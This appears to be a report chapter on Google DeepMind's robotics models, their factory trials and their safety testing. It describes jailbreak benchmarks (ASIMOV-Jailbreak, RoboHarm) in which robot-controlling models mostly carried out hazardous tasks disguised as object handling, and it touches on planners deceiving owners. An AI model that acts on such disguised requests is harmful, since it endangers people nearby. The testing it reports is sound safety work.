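In November, Google DeepMind announced a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it tested on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the kind of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. These are relative gains, so a robot that had succeeded at a task 40% of the time might now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*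 (2026) reports, for example, that success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took loose metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in matching containers. ER tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Apptronik's chief executive credited a few weeks of extra training for a marked improvement, and that performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

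Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long each took or how fast the line ran. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell how close the robot is to replacing a worker. If the 96% refers to single brackets, the robot fails on one in 25. Nomagic's customers expect a failure rate 40 times lower before they use a robot in a warehouse.

The factory job also has little use for a general planner. The production line sets the order of the brackets, and a conventional program could track which one is next. A general planner might still help the robot notice an empty bin or recover from a dropped part, but the published result doesn't include a comparison with a simpler planner. It is therefore evidence that builders use general models even for narrow work, but not that the work requires them.

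### What the safety tests cover

The planner is a general model with extra training. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), its model card (a developer's short description of what a model is for and how it did in tests), says that Google DeepMind built it on Gemini 3.5 Flash, using the training data for Gemini 3.5 and data on physical reasoning. The card reports results on following safety instructions and monitoring nearby people, and says that ER 2 complies with the company's content rules about as well as Flash does. It gives no results for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. For known limitations, it refers readers to Flash's card.

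Running those tests only on the underlying model is reasonable if robot training adds no dangerous abilities, and the studies of forgetting suggest that it more often removes abilities. But the safety of a household robot then depends partly on tests of a general model that wasn't designed for household work. Google DeepMind runs such tests on its frontier models. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes separate assessments of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

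The company tests its smallest action model for quite different things: how often the robot collides with objects, how well it moves and how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes this model, a VLA that was developed from the company's small Gemma models and runs on the robot's own computer. It can output only movements, which the model card treats as a protection against harmful text. That makes sense for this model, but it would be less reassuring if the same robot also had a planner that can write text.

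The ASIMOV benchmarks cover dangers that arise when a general model directs a robot. ASIMOV-Agentic, introduced with Gemini Robotics 2, measures whether the planner refuses to make unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with version 2.5, contains hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for ER 2. 凤凰网科技 points out that the higher score belongs to Argon, a general model, and not to Gemini Robotics 2.5.

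These benchmarks test whether a robot will do something harmful in the room, not whether its planner could deceive its owner or break into a computer. Protections within the room are also incomplete. ER 2 can stop a humanoid when somebody comes near and restart it when the area is clear, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The ER 2 card also says customers should not use the model for safety-critical work.

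Tests with real arms have been less encouraging. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, describes RoboHarm, a benchmark in which researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2 to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. The three systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

A system that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still fail at it, especially if it can barely load a dishwasher. RoboHarm and ASIMOV-Jailbreak tested different models, so their scores don't contradict each other. But the result weakens the hope, raised by GPT-4o's objections to Russell's cancer plan, that a model with broad knowledge of people will keep its safeguards when it controls a robot. A model may be able to explain in conversation why an act is wrong and still carry it out when someone presents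 it as an object-handling task.

### Does a household robot need such a general planner?

A household robot may be dangerously general simply because its planner is. Whether Gemini 3.5 Flash comes near any of the published thresholds has to be established by testing the model, and the result also applies to any robot built around it. The same will be true of any stronger model that replaces it.

Much of this risk exists without the robot. Anyone can rent access to ER 2 over the internet, and a criminal who wants help with fraud doesn't need a robot. The robot adds a body, cameras in the home and whatever accounts its owner connects. Berman and colleagues warn that tests of a model by itself will understate what it can do with a competent controller. For example, a VLA that can use a pipette is harmless if it knows nothing about pathogens, but it could do some of the laboratory work for a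 planner that knows about them and would otherwise need a person. Together they would come closer to OpenAI's highest biological tier than either would separately, although using a pipette is a very small part of making a weapon.

Dividing the work between two models also gives the robot's makers some control. The planner's instructions to the VLA can be in plain words, which a person or another program can read and block. The makers can also remove tools the robot doesn't need, or replace the planner without retraining the VLA. They would have fewer places to intervene in a single network that turned images straight into movements.

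Household chores alone give little reason to use such a broad planner, since π0.5 and Figure's robots tidied unfamiliar homes without one. A robot that only makes beds and puts away toys doesn't need most of a frontier model's knowledge.

The strongest case for a general planner comes from the requests people will make. If somebody says, "My mother is staying here after her hip operation, so get the house ready," the robot should move the rug she could trip over, put what she needs at waist height, and leave her a chair that is easy to get out of. It might also need to know that her walking frame must be within reach of the bed. None of this is in the request, and no list of chores would include all of it. Other requests involve institutions, such as "Leave the parcel by the door unless it has to be back by Friday," which may require the robot to read a shop's returns policy. Even J. Storrs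 Hall's coffee test begins with a robot explaining to a stranger why it has come to the door.

The simulated contests support this argument to some extent, since general models followed instructions better than specialised policies did, even when they were worse at handling objects. If owners expect to ask a robot for anything they like, its builders can't train it for each request, and it needs broad knowledge of people to do its job.

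Safety is another reason to use a general planner. The On-Device 2 card recommends pairing a small VLA with an embodied reasoning model, so that the system can judge whether an action makes sense as well as whether the arm will hit anything. For example, a robot needs to know a fair amount about toddlers to recognise that handing one a knife is dangerous. Removing the general planner might therefore make a robot less able to deceive people but more likely to injure them by accident.

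But even an open-ended request calls for particular kinds of knowledge. Preparing a house for a patient takes common sense about bodies, furniture and family life, but not the ability to find flaws in software or design a toxin. Planning a day's care is also very different from planning a fraud that will last for months. So a planner with broad knowledge of everyday life may be able to handle such requests without being dangerously general.

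Nobody has clearly shown that a smaller planner is enough for such requests. π0.5 and Figure's robots had been trained on the chores in their tests, and no robot spent weeks with a family that could ask it for anything. The nearest evidence is Hansen and Xu's report that ER 2 comes close to much larger models at finding events in video, at four times their speed and with a fraction of the computation. That shows a smaller model can do one part of the planner's job, but not that it can work out what a convalescent mother needs.

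Robot builders have a commercial reason to look for the smallest planner that will do the job, because a robot that stops mid-task to think for half a minute is of little use. So far, though, Google DeepMind has achieved the necessary speed with a lighter general model rather than one trained only on household life. ER 2 is fast enough to direct a moving robot, and it can still search the web and call any tool that a developer connects.
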